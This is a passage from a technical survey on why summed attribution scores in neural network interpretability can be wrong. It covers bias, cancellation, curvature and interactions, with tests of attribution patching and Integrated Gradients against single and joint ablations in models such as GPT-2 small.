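Independent errors do little harm because positive and negative errors mostly cancel. Each score is typically wrong by as much as the effect it estimates, but the sum is 10 with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Adding more features reduces the sum's relative error.

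A correlation of 0.01 between two features' errors is too weak to notice in a plot, but 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs, and that correlation across all of them raises the standard deviation of the summed error from 0.1 to about 1. Even a correlation of 0.0001 would double the variance compared with uncorrelated errors. Some correlation is plausible because all the features affect the output through the same later layers. If those layers are unusually curved on a particular prompt, many scores may be wrong in the same direction.

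A shared bias of 0.0005 per feature adds 5 to the total. With this bias, the relative error is 50% no matter how many features are included.

Interactions between features cause an error in the sum even when every individual score is exact. An average interaction of one ten-millionth of a logit is only a ten-thousandth of one feature's effect, but over 49,995,000 pairs it adds up to 5 logits. Ablating two features at a time would probably not reveal an interaction this small, because standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a logit near 10 to about the nearest millionth. The total is large because the average interaction is not zero. Interactions of the same size with random signs would add only about 0.0007 logits.

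The two right-hand columns also show why a successful test on a small group is weak evidence about a large one. In a joint ablation of 40 features, interactions would change the total by 0.2%, but the same average interaction would change the total for 10,000 features by 50%. The average interaction may change as the group grows, so only ablating the large group can show how much interactions change its total.

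### Scores of opposite sign

Now suppose that 5,000 features each add 0.002 and the other 5,000 each subtract 0.0018. The positive features contribute 10 and the negative features −9, so the net effect is 1, while the gross effect, which ignores signs, is 19. If the scores of the positive features were all 5% too large, their total would be 10.5 and the net effect would be 1.5, which is 50% too large.

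If both halves were 5% too large, or both 5% too small, the net would be off by only 5%. Larger errors arise when a method treats the two halves differently, as a gradient-based score might if features that promote an answer and features that suppress it act through different later heads. In the worst case, with one half 5% too large and the other 5% too small, the error in the net is 0.95. Independent errors of 5% would again be harmless, since the resulting error in the sum would have a standard deviation of about 0.01.

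The ratio of gross to net is therefore worth reporting with any signed sum. It is 19 in this example, and it is the largest factor by which summing can magnify a relative error in the scores. When the ratio is near 1, cancellation is not a concern, although bias and interactions still are.

### Discarding the small scores

Researchers often keep only the scores above some cut-off, because there are too many features to inspect. Suppose that 100 strong features add 0.05 each and 10,000 weak ones add 0.001 each. The strong features total 5 and the weak ones total 10, so a cut-off of 0.01 keeps only a third of the total effect, even though each score it discards looks negligible.

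Dropping scores below a cut-off can distort the total by removing more scores of one sign than the other. If 5,000 features each score 0.002 and another 5,000 each score −0.0018, a cut-off of 0.0019 on absolute scores keeps all the positive features and none of the negative ones. The remaining scores add up to 10, when the true net effect is 1.

Noise also inflates the total when only high-scoring features are kept, because features with positive errors are more likely to pass the threshold. For example, suppose 10,000 features each truly add 0.001, their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.001, and only features scoring above 0.002 are kept. About 1,590 features pass. Their scores add up to about 4.0, but their true effects add up to only 1.6. Scoring the selected features again on new prompts would remove this excess if the new errors are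 independent of the old ones.

Which features pass the cut-off can also depend heavily on the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by averaging gradient-based scores over prompts and then selecting connections. They repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. On average, two of these circuits shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. They note that some of the instability may come from a few connections close to the cut-off, and that their measure of overlap counts every connection equally. The strongest connections may therefore be more stable than this figure suggests.

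### Averaging over prompts

Averaging each feature's score over many prompts reduces any error that varies independently from prompt to prompt. With 1,000 prompts, the standard deviation of that error falls by a factor of about 32, whether or not the errors are correlated across features. In the example with 10,000 features, the error falls from 0.1 to 0.003 for independent noise and from 1 to 0.03 for correlated noise.

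The bias stays at 5 however many prompts we add, because every prompt contributes the same error. An interaction that is the same on every prompt also remains. The summed scores come to 15 with a standard error of 0.03, which is misleadingly precise because the true total is 10. Resampling the prompts wouldn't reveal the problem, because every resample has the same bias. This matters in practice because Zhang and colleagues found that the errors left in attribution patching after averaging mostly have the same sign across heads.

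The number of prompts needed depends on how much the scores vary across prompts. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of ablating each connection on each prompt, and found that the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean. For attribution-patching scores, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. By the usual formula, reducing the standard error to 5% of the mean would take about 100 prompts with exact ablation and at least 400 with attribution-patching scores that vary this much. The attribution-patching scores were also generally smaller on average than the true effects, and using more prompts doesn't correct that.

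Variation between prompts can be systematic. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) scored the connections in GPT-2 small separately for each of 1,000 prompts to be completed with a singular or plural verb. The prompts came from several sentence templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups.

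An average over both kinds of template may then describe neither. Suppose that one set of features adds 10 to the logit difference on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, and a second set does the reverse. Each set has a true average effect of 5, but ablating either one lowers the logit difference by 10 or 0 on any given prompt. Wu and colleagues therefore run the search separately for each template, and doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task with countless possible phrasings.

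### Noise along the path of Integrated Gradients

Errors can also accumulate along the path of Integrated Gradients. Part of the error is numerical, because a computer replaces the integral with a finite number of steps. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a standard bound for one segment of a path:

error ≤ L · (length of the segment)² / 2m

where m is the number of steps and L limits how fast the gradient can change. Doubling the steps halves the bound.

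Completeness provides a simple check. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the summed scores and the change in output equals the numerical error of the whole integral. However, the gap measures error only in the sum, not in the individual scores.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) checked both by scoring 16,384 routes through an image network. With 8 steps, the fewest tested, the gap was already below 1% of the change in output. The individual scores needed more steps to stabilize. For the vast majority of images, the list of top routes at 64 steps overlapped by more than 0.9 with the list at 512 steps. Language models can need many more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reports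 that Falcon, Llama and Mistral models needed about 500, and it used 1,000 for a Qwen model.

More steps don't help if the gradients themselves vary erratically along the path. Early analyses of this problem dealt with image classifiers. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) compared the gradient at each point with the rate at which the output changed along the path. The gradient was about ten times larger, so most of it pointed in directions that had little to do with the change in output. These irrelevant parts did not cancel over the path because the gradients at different points were correlated, and pixels that contributed nothing to the prediction ended up with non-zero scores.

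Their remedy is a different path that moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients at each step, typically the lowest 10%. The scores still add up to the change in output, as they do for any path. The maps look cleaner and did better in nearly all of their tests. But changing the path also changes which removals' effects the scores can predict, so a cleaner map may be no better at predicting the effect of a particular ablation.

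*IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) splits each step into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. The second part leaves the output unchanged, to a first approximation, but alters the scores of individual pixels. *IDGI* treats this part as noise and removes it by dividing each step's change in output among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients.

The method of Yang and colleagues can make correct scores wrong. For f = x₁ + 2x₂ at (1, 1), ablating the inputs separately lowers the output by 1 and 2, and Integrated Gradients gives exactly these scores. Yang and colleagues' method divides the total of 3 in proportion to the squared gradients, 1 and 4, which gives 0.6 and 2.4. These scores still sum to 3, but neither matches the effect of ablation, because what Yang and colleagues call noise is part of the correct scores for a linear function.

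In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) model the gradient as a smooth signal plus random noise that is independent at every point of the path. They prove that weighting each gradient by its distance from the baseline, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, reduces the variance of each score to a third. In simulations with three simple functions, the variance fell to between 33% and 34%. They added noise with the assumed properties directly to the gradients, so the simulations confirm the algebra but provide no evidence about trained networks. The correlated gradients that Kapishnikov and colleagues observed do not fit the assumption of independence.

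Another drawback of the weighting is that the scores now add up to the output minus its average along the path, rather than the output minus the baseline output. For a linear function, this halves every score. The standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58% of its original value, so the noise becomes larger relative to the score.

Adding up scores within regions can also make the picture less noisy. Sarpong and Commey describe XRAI, a method that divides an image into regions, sums the Integrated Gradients scores of the pixels in each region and divides the total by the region's area. If the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent, most of it cancels in the sum, but shared noise remains, as a shared bias does in the sum over 10,000 features.

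Applying Integrated Gradients to activations inside a network can bias the scores even without noise. A common version moves the input in a straight line, averages the gradient with respect to an internal activation, and multiplies by the total change in that activation. The resulting score can be wrong if the activation changes at an uneven rate. Suppose that the activation equals α² when the input has covered a fraction α of the path, and that the output is the square of the activation. The output rises from 0 to 1, so the score should be 1. But the average gradient is 2/3 and the activation changes by 1, which gives a score of 2/3. Using more steps does not remove this error, because the estimate converges to 2/3.

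Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step, a quantity called conductance. This gives the correct score of 1 in the example. They prove that, when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance ranks the branches by the size of their true effects, while the common version can misrank them. In their experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models, circuits selected using conductance were at least as stable across samples of prompts as those selected using the common version, with similar faithfulness.

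## Tests against removing one component at a time

The previous section used mostly invented errors to show how errors combine in a sum. Researchers can measure the real errors by patching one component at a time and comparing the effect with that component's score. These tests check only individual scores, but they show how large the errors are, which components have them and whether they share a sign.

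### Early comparisons

Syed and colleagues used attribution patching to score the connections of a small transformer that completes Python docstrings, then patched the connections and measured the effects. The scores explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects, and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. Syed and colleagues interpret the slope as a sign that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

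However, a uniform doubling would put all the points on one line, with an R² of 1. The observed R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52. The slope of a least-squares line is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads, so the scores and the effects must have had nearly the same spread, and the low slope comes mostly from scatter.

The largest scores were overestimates. When Syed and colleagues moved one of these activations gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the output rose quickly at first and then more slowly, so the initial slope predicted too large a change. Even so, on two of three tasks, ranking connections by their scores recovered known circuits better than ACDC, an automated search that patches the connections directly. Scores of inaccurate size can therefore still give a useful ranking, although adding them up requires accurate sizes.

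Overestimates do little harm if researchers then patch the highest-scoring components, because patching exposes the error. An important component with a tiny score is a bigger problem, because it ranks too low for anyone to test it. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses.

The first cause is saturated attention. A head computes its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current token with key vectors from earlier tokens. If only one key varies, the weight on its token is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z depends on how well the key matches the query. Suppose that patching the key changes z from 6 to −6. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, so the head stops attending to that token. But the curve is almost flat at z = 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.03.

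Their fix is to recompute the attention weights with the patched query or key and use gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes. In a test on the model Pythia-12B, this fix accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking.

The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. In the example from the first section, a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.9 gave a true effect of 0.1 but a score of 0.01. Kramár and colleagues recompute the scores once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. They then add up the absolute values of each component's scores and divide by the number of layers minus one.

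Suppose the example network has 11 layers and the indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives a score of 1, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other nine still gives 0.01. The new score is (1 + 0.09)/10 = 0.109, which is high enough to notice. It is close to 0.1 only by coincidence, because the method is meant to keep components from being missed, not to measure their effects.

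Kramár and colleagues examined three neurons whose ranks improved greatly with this method. For two of them, the direct effects were 5 and 12 times as large as the total effects, as expected if effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

They also propose a way to bound the effects that remain hidden. After setting aside the high-scoring components, they patch random subsets of the rest. If each subset contains half of the remaining components, for example, a component with a large hidden effect will be in about half of the subsets, and those will tend to give different results from the others. The chance that ten such subsets all leave out a particular component is about 1 in 1,000. So if the results barely vary, a large hidden effect is unlikely.

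This bound relies on joint ablation, so interactions between components can affect it. A component may have a large effect when patched alone but a small one when half of the others change too. But testing subsets shows whether the many low-scoring components have a large effect together, which patching them one at a time can't do.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component itself. For neurons in three model families, they compared the curvature of the neuron's activation function with the curvature of the final output. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the scores with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than with no correction.

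In the notation of the previous section, component i has score gᵢ and curvature Gᵢᵢ along the direction of the patch. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of the first omitted term relative to the attribution score:

reliability score = |Gᵢᵢ| / (2|gᵢ|)

Despite the measure's name, a high value means the attribution score is unreliable. A value near 1 means curvature could cancel the estimate or double it. The corrected estimate is gᵢ + ½Gᵢᵢ. In their timings, computing it made attribution patching take nearly three times as long.

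The correction helps only if the patch is small enough for a quadratic to describe the output. Suppose the output changes by 1 − e^(−4t) as a component moves a fraction t of the way to its replacement value. The true effect is 0.98, the attribution score is 4 and the curvature is −16, so the reliability score is 2. The corrected estimate is 4 − 8 = −4, which has the wrong sign and is further from the true effect than the original score. Zhang and Wang also offer a version that splits the patch into several steps and corrects each one. With five steps, the estimate in this example is 0.86.

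Zhang and Wang tested the reliability score on 3,600 attribution scores for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the attribution scores that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all attribution scores, and only 36% of the flagged ones were that far off. These rates imply that about 16% of the attribution scores were wrong by more than half. Given one of these and one more accurate attribution score, the reliability score was higher for the worse one 70% of the time. They also divided components into quarters by the size of their true effects. Within each of the upper three quarters, the reliability score was higher for the worse one more than 97% of the time in every model tested. The reliability score is thus least useful for components with small effects, which are the ones people add up in large numbers.

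The typical error also depends on what is patched. The table gives the median relative error of attribution patching in Zhang and Wang's tests.

| Type of component | Median error |
|---|---|
| Attention heads (four models) | 4% to 7% |
| Neurons, patched after their activation function (two models) | 4% to 6% |
| Neurons, patched before their activation function (three models) | 33% to 35% |
| Whole residual stream (two models) | 42% to 45% |

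Replacing the residual stream changes the contributions of all earlier components at once. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M, the error was about ten times as large for the residual stream as for single heads. One likely reason is that the network is close to linear only for small changes. If so, accurate scores for many small components are weak evidence that their sum is accurate.

Normalisation was another suspected source of error. Transformers repeatedly rescale the residual stream with a step called LayerNorm, which makes every component's effect depend on all the others. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced this step in GPT-2 models with a fixed linear one and fine-tuned the models to work without it. They tested direct logit attribution, which estimates the part of a head's effect that doesn't pass through later components.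 Its average error fell from 49% of the average effect to zero, because the path from a head to the logits was now linear.

Removing LayerNorm didn't significantly improve the accuracy of attribution patching. Attribution patching also covers indirect effects, which pass through later attention heads and neurons, and these are still nonlinear. In the modified models, the direct effects of several heads add up exactly, but their total effects don't necessarily do so.

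Another way to reduce curvature error is to take the gradient halfway between the original activation and its replacement. If the output is t², the slope at t = 0 predicts no change between 0 and 1, while the slope at t = 0.5 correctly predicts a change of 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the two gradients for patches of a model's whole internal state. On mirrored sets of examples, the starting-point gradient used in attribution patching has, to leading order, twice the error of the midpoint gradient, with the opposite sign. The errors are presumably this close in size because the largest curvature errors cancel between the two directions, which wouldn't happen in a one-way test.

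### Errors for the largest effects

Zhang and Wang's main test covers the five attention heads with the largest measured effects. They average the absolute errors of these heads' scores and divide the result by the range of the true effects. The table gives the results for three tasks. In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In factual completion, it predicts the next word of a factual statement.

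| Task | Model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| | GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| | Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Greater-than | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.6% | not given |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
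| | Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
| | GPT-2 small | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Factual completion | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| | Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The one-step correction raised the error for Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task from 22% to 47%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches too large for a quadratic approximation, as in the exponential example above. Using five steps reduced the error to 18%.

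The paper states that the one-step correction reduces the top-five error on attention heads by 72% to 90%, but its table doesn't support this. Apart from the Pythia case, the reductions range from 4% to 62%, except for a 92% reduction for Gemma-2-2B on the greater-than task. That result is doubtful because, according to a note in the paper, the task needs two-digit numbers to be single tokens and Gemma splits them. The 72% to 90% range instead matches the results for all heads, where the correction reduced the median error from 4–7% to about 1%. The correction therefore works well for a typical head, whose score was already fairly accurate, but much less well for the heads with the largest effects.

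Curvature doesn't seem to explain all of the remaining error. Zhang and Wang also applied Integrated Gradients to each head separately, moving only that head's activation. With enough steps, this should recover the exact effect of patching the head. But with 10 steps, the error on factual completion was 41% for Gemma-2-2B and 64% for Pythia-410M, almost the same as with the five-step correction. For Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, the error was 17% with 10 steps and 18% with 35. Both methods should approach the measured effect, but they give similar results that differ from it, possibly because the scores and the measurements describe slightly different patches.

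Running Integrated Gradients for each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt at ten steps, or about 25 GPU-days per task. The correction takes much less computation because, as Zhang and Wang describe it, they multiply the matrix of second derivatives by the changes in all heads at once and then read off each head's part. As the previous section showed, this product mixes each head's own curvature with its interactions with the other heads. It gives a correction for one head alone only if those interactions are small or cancel, and Zhang and colleagues found them to be large in Qwen3-8B.

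Large errors on a few heads can change which heads appear to matter. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (L4H11) helps with the indirect-object task by detecting the repeated name. It has the 7th largest effect of the 144 heads, at 0.765, but its attribution-patching score is only 0.174, which ranks 27th. Anyone who kept only the 20 highest-scoring heads would have missed it. The reliability score of 1.32 correctly flags this head. The one-step correction raises its rank to 12th and its estimate to 0.404, which is still only about half the true effect.

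Researchers can save compute by correcting only the flagged heads. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the compute. In tests of three other models with a threshold of 0.3, the method flagged 7% to 19% of components but reduced the median error by only 10% to 30%.

### Shared errors

Using exact measurements, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2, and that each component's error on one set of prompts was strongly correlated with its error on another. Exactly measuring the few components with the largest errors would therefore remove most of the error, but these aren't always the components with the highest scores, because a large effect doesn't always mean a large error.

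On a single prompt, the errors also tend to share a sign. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer had the same sign in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task. Independent random signs would almost never be this uneven across the 14,336 neurons in a layer. The signs were more balanced in the other cases, so the bias varies from prompt to prompt.

Their method, Guided-AP, uses this pattern. Given 256 exact measurements per layer, it first patches 64 neurons chosen to cover the whole range of scores. It adds the median of their errors to the score of every unmeasured neuron, then uses the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the highest scores. Compared with using the same computing time to measure only the highest-scoring neurons, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% in the larger Qwen3-32B.

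The 64 neurons have to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the shift from the highest-scoring neurons, the average error was higher than with no shift in eight of nine settings, and it almost doubled on Gemma's indirect-object task. Checking only the highest scores is therefore a poor guide to errors in the lower scores, which make up most of a long sum.

The scores of these neurons were accurate to begin with. On Gemma-2-9B, the absolute errors of plain attribution patching added up to 1.4% to 1.8% of the absolute effects, and Guided-AP reduced this to 0.7% to 1.2%. Even errors this small can matter for a signed sum if positive and negative effects largely cancel. With a gross-to-net ratio of 19, as in the earlier example, errors of 1.5% that all have the same sign would change the total by more than a quarter.

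Guided-AP would need a small change to correct a sum. The median is a good shift for individual scores because a few large errors barely affect it, and it did better than the mean in all nine settings. But the error in a sum is the mean error times the number of components. An analyst who wants the total could estimate the mean error from a random sample and multiply it by the number of unmeasured components. The few large errors would make this estimate noisy, so the analyst would need a larger sample or separate measurements of the components most likely to have them. The corrected sum would still be the sum of the separate effects, not the joint effect.

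Averaging over prompts left most of the bias in place. Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of attention heads over 100 prompts in six combinations of model and task, then compared these averages with the averaged true effects. The sum of the signed errors was 81% to 96% as large as the sum of the absolute errors, so adding the averages across heads would cancel little of the error, as with the shared bias in the previous section.

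A recurring bias can be estimated from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues used measurements from 50 prompts to estimate each measured head's average error, then subtracted it from that head's average on new prompts. This reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual completion in two Qwen models, but increased it by 52% on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B. They had chosen which heads to measure on each prompt by the size of the heads' scores, and they think this made the measured errors unrepresentative.

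### Other ways to pass gradients back

Several methods change how the gradient is computed, without any exact measurements. GIM, by Edin and colleagues, changes how gradients pass through the softmax in attention. When one attention weight falls, the others rise, which can make ordinary gradients too small. In Zhang and Wang's tests on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error on attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, while their own correction reduced it to 1.0%. But GIM increased the top-five error in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, including a rise from 18% to 55% for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Zhang and Wang note that GIM is designed to find faithful sets of connections, not to be accurate on individual heads.

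In the same comparison, Kramár and colleagues' fixes reduced the error on heads to 2.9% but barely changed the error on neurons. Zhang and Wang had to reimplement the method from the paper, and they describe its gradient-blocking step as dropping components whose activation region changes, rather than blocking each layer in turn, so the comparison may not be a fair test of the original method.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes two other methods. One of them, RelP, keeps the difference in activation but multiplies it by a relevance signal instead of a gradient. The rules for passing this signal back preserve the total attribution from one layer to the next, and the method still needs only one backward pass. Preserving the total doesn't guarantee that the individual shares are accurate, which is also true of the completeness property.

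EAP-IG averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. All components change together along this path, so each component's score includes its interactions with the others, whereas a single patch changes only one component. Zhang and Wang therefore treat EAP-IG as measuring something different from Integrated Gradients applied to one head at a time. Méloux and colleagues showed that EAP-IG scores vary with the sample of prompts, and Zhang and Wang add that the scores also vary with the hyperparameters.

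### Matching the replacement value

A score can also disagree with a measured effect because the two assume different replacement values. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested this on flyvis, a neural network that follows the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system and estimates motion. Dhawan separately removed each of the network's 604 classes of connection between cell types, in ten trained versions of the network, and recorded the effect on two measures of its response to moving patterns.

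Each removal replaced the connection's current with one of several values, including zero and the connection's average current on other films, which showed movement in different directions. Dhawan avoided using the average over the test film as the main standard because that average still carries information about the film.

The attribution score for replacement with zero is the connection's strength times the gradient. The score for replacement with an average also subtracts the effect that the gradient predicts for the average current. Dhawan compared both scores with the measured effects of replacing each connection's current with its average on the other films. The rank correlation was 0.872 for the average-based score and 0.126 for the zero-based score. The zero-based score had a correlation of about 0.89 with the measured effects of replacement with zero. The gradients were therefore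 accurate enough, and the zero-based score's low correlation came from comparing its predictions for replacement with zero with the effects of replacement with an average.

The mismatch mattered much less for finding the most important connections. A connection with one of the 20 largest effects outranked a randomly chosen other connection 97% of the time with the matching score and 93% of the time with the zero-based score. On average, the matching score ranked 13 of these 20 connections in its top 20, and the zero-based score ranked about 10. A score with the wrong baseline can therefore still produce a reasonable shortlist, but the sum of its values would predict little.

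Integrated Gradients did worse than the simple gradient, even with matching replacement values. Its rank correlations with the measured effects were 0.565 and 0.385 for the two measures of behaviour, compared with 0.884 and 0.860 for the simple gradient. Dhawan's path changes all 604 connection classes together, while the measurements replace one at a time. The Integrated Gradients scores nearly added up to the change in output, with a median gap of about 0.6% of the network's normal response. So in a trained network, as in the worked examples, scores can add up almost exactly and still predict single removals poorly.

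The scores also work better on some models than on others. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions, for example by replacing words with synonyms, changing "left" to "right" or deleting the text. They then patched the attention output of selected layers in the part of each model that generates movements. Their measure M was the error in the predicted movement.

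The correlation between attribution-patching scores and measured effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5. For π0.5, the scores were generally too small, especially in the early layers, and some had the wrong sign. In four layers, when the altered instruction reversed a direction, the scores were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but the measured effects were negative and at least 38 times as large in magnitude. Leaving out the instructions that reversed a direction raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they don't explain the low correlation.

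Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the later layers, or that reversed directions cross a threshold. GR00T N1.7 also has separate attention layers for language, while in π0.5 the movement generator shares attention with the language model. Wulff and Cangelosi offer only as a hypothesis that this difference is linked to the reliability of the scores, since the models differ in other ways too. They also used the scores to help choose which layers to patch, so the comparison may have left out layers where the scores missed a large effect. A good correlation in one model is therefore little reason to skip the check in another, even for the same task.

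### What single removals miss

Even if every score perfectly matched the effect of patching its component alone, the sum of the scores could still be wrong because it would leave out the interactions between components. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about Guided-AP, that accurate estimates for individual components don't show that a circuit made from them is faithful.

Single removals can also make necessary information look dispensable. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, two or more components can each reverse a decision when patched, although ablating any one of them never does. For example, suppose two components each add 0.5 to a total, and the model answers "yes" if the total is above zero. Setting either one to zero leaves 0.5, so the answer stays "yes". But patching either one with an activation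 from a contrasting prompt that contributes −1 lowers the total to −0.5 and changes the answer to "no". An analyst who used only zero ablation would conclude that neither component matters, although ablating both would remove all support for "yes".

Self-repair can also hide a component's contribution, so an attribution score that differs from the measured effect of removing the component isn't necessarily a worse description of the normal run.

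Dhawan's experiments show that the effects of removing connections one at a time can be a poor guide to the effect of removing many together. He ranked the 604 connection classes by their true single effects, kept the top ones, and set the rest to zero. The kept classes had to reproduce the full network's response on at least six of eight test films. Across the ten networks, this took a median of 320 classes, more than half of the total. Ranking by Integrated Gradients also took 320, even though its scores agreed less well with single removals, and ranking by the simple gradient took all 604. Many classes with small effects on their own were evidently needed once so many others were gone.

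## Tests against removing many components together

Many connection classes in Dhawan's fly network had little effect alone but mattered once others were gone. Joint ablation can detect this dependence. If removing a group has a different effect from the sum of its members' separate effects, more accurate scores for single components won't eliminate the difference.

### Interactions of every order

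Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that a joint effect splits exactly into single effects and interactions. Let e(S) be the fall in the output after ablating all the components in the set S. For a group C,

e(C) = Σ over components i in C of e(i) + Σ over subsets T of C with two or more members of I(T)

where the interaction of a subset T is

I(T) = Σ over subsets R of T of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · e(R)

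The interaction between two components is their joint effect minus their two single effects, as in the worked examples. For three components, it is the joint effect minus the single effects and the pairwise interactions. Unlike the Taylor expansion, this formula needs no derivatives, has no remainder and still holds when one component feeds another.

Suppose any one of three components is enough to keep the output at 1. Ablating one or two changes nothing, so every individual effect and every pairwise interaction is zero. Ablating all three lowers the output to 0, and this effect is due entirely to the three-way interaction. An analyst who tested every pair but no larger group would conclude that none of the components matters.

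A group of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 interactions, which is more than 67 million for 26 attention heads. Nobody can measure them all separately, but their total is easy to find by subtracting the sum of the single effects from the effect of one joint ablation.

### Adding up the indirect-object circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the joint effects of ablating attention heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sentences from the indirect-object task. They ablated each head by replacing its activation with its value on a matching sentence with three unrelated names.

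| Ablated heads | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

The first two effects add up to 6.19, so the interaction between the two groups is about −2.5. Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 sentences. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. A single score for these heads can't predict both results, because the sign of their effect depends on whether the circuit is intact.

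Within the circuit, the sum is closer to the joint effect. The 26 single effects reported by Vaidyanathan and colleagues add up to 5.66, 19% more than the joint effect of 4.75. The error is modest because much larger interactions cancel out. Of the circuit's 325 pairwise interactions, the paper lists 44 that involve one of the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name.

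Thirty-six of these pairs combine an S-inhibition head with an earlier head that helps detect the repetition. Their interactions are all negative and total −3.49. The earlier heads supply information to the S-inhibition heads, so adding the effects of removing each head alone counts part of the damage twice.

The other eight pairs combine an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover, and their interactions total +2.62. Ablating one of the negative name movers, L10H7, normally raises the logit difference by 1.25, but by only 0.62 if the S-inhibition head L8H6 has already been removed.

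The total for the whole circuit therefore can't be used to judge smaller groups within it. For example, L8H6 has a single effect of 1.21, and L5H5, one of the repetition-detecting heads, has a single effect of 1.08. Their interaction of −0.50 reduces the joint effect to 1.79, so the sum of their single effects, 2.29, is 28% too high.

The sum of individual effects can also be smaller than the joint effect. On the greater-than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated two early blocks of ordinary neurons in GPT-2 small, MLP1 and MLP2, by replacing each block's output with its average over prompts whose starting year ended in 01. Ablating MLP1 lowered the average logit of correct years relative to that of incorrect years by 0.374, and ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517. These effects sum to 0.891, about a fifth less than the 1.107 drop from ablating both.

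Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the positive interaction as a sign that the two blocks partly do the same job. Replacing the average with activations from individual contrasting prompts gave nearly the same interaction, 0.194 instead of 0.216. Four of the other five pairs among the first four blocks had negative interactions, as would be expected if each block relied on the ones before it.

### Self-repair

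Wang and colleagues described self-repair in 2022 with the backup name movers of GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found it in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, where layers compensated for the loss of earlier ones. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), Rushing and Nanda later traced some of the compensation to LayerNorm and some to a small number of neurons. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single mechanism.

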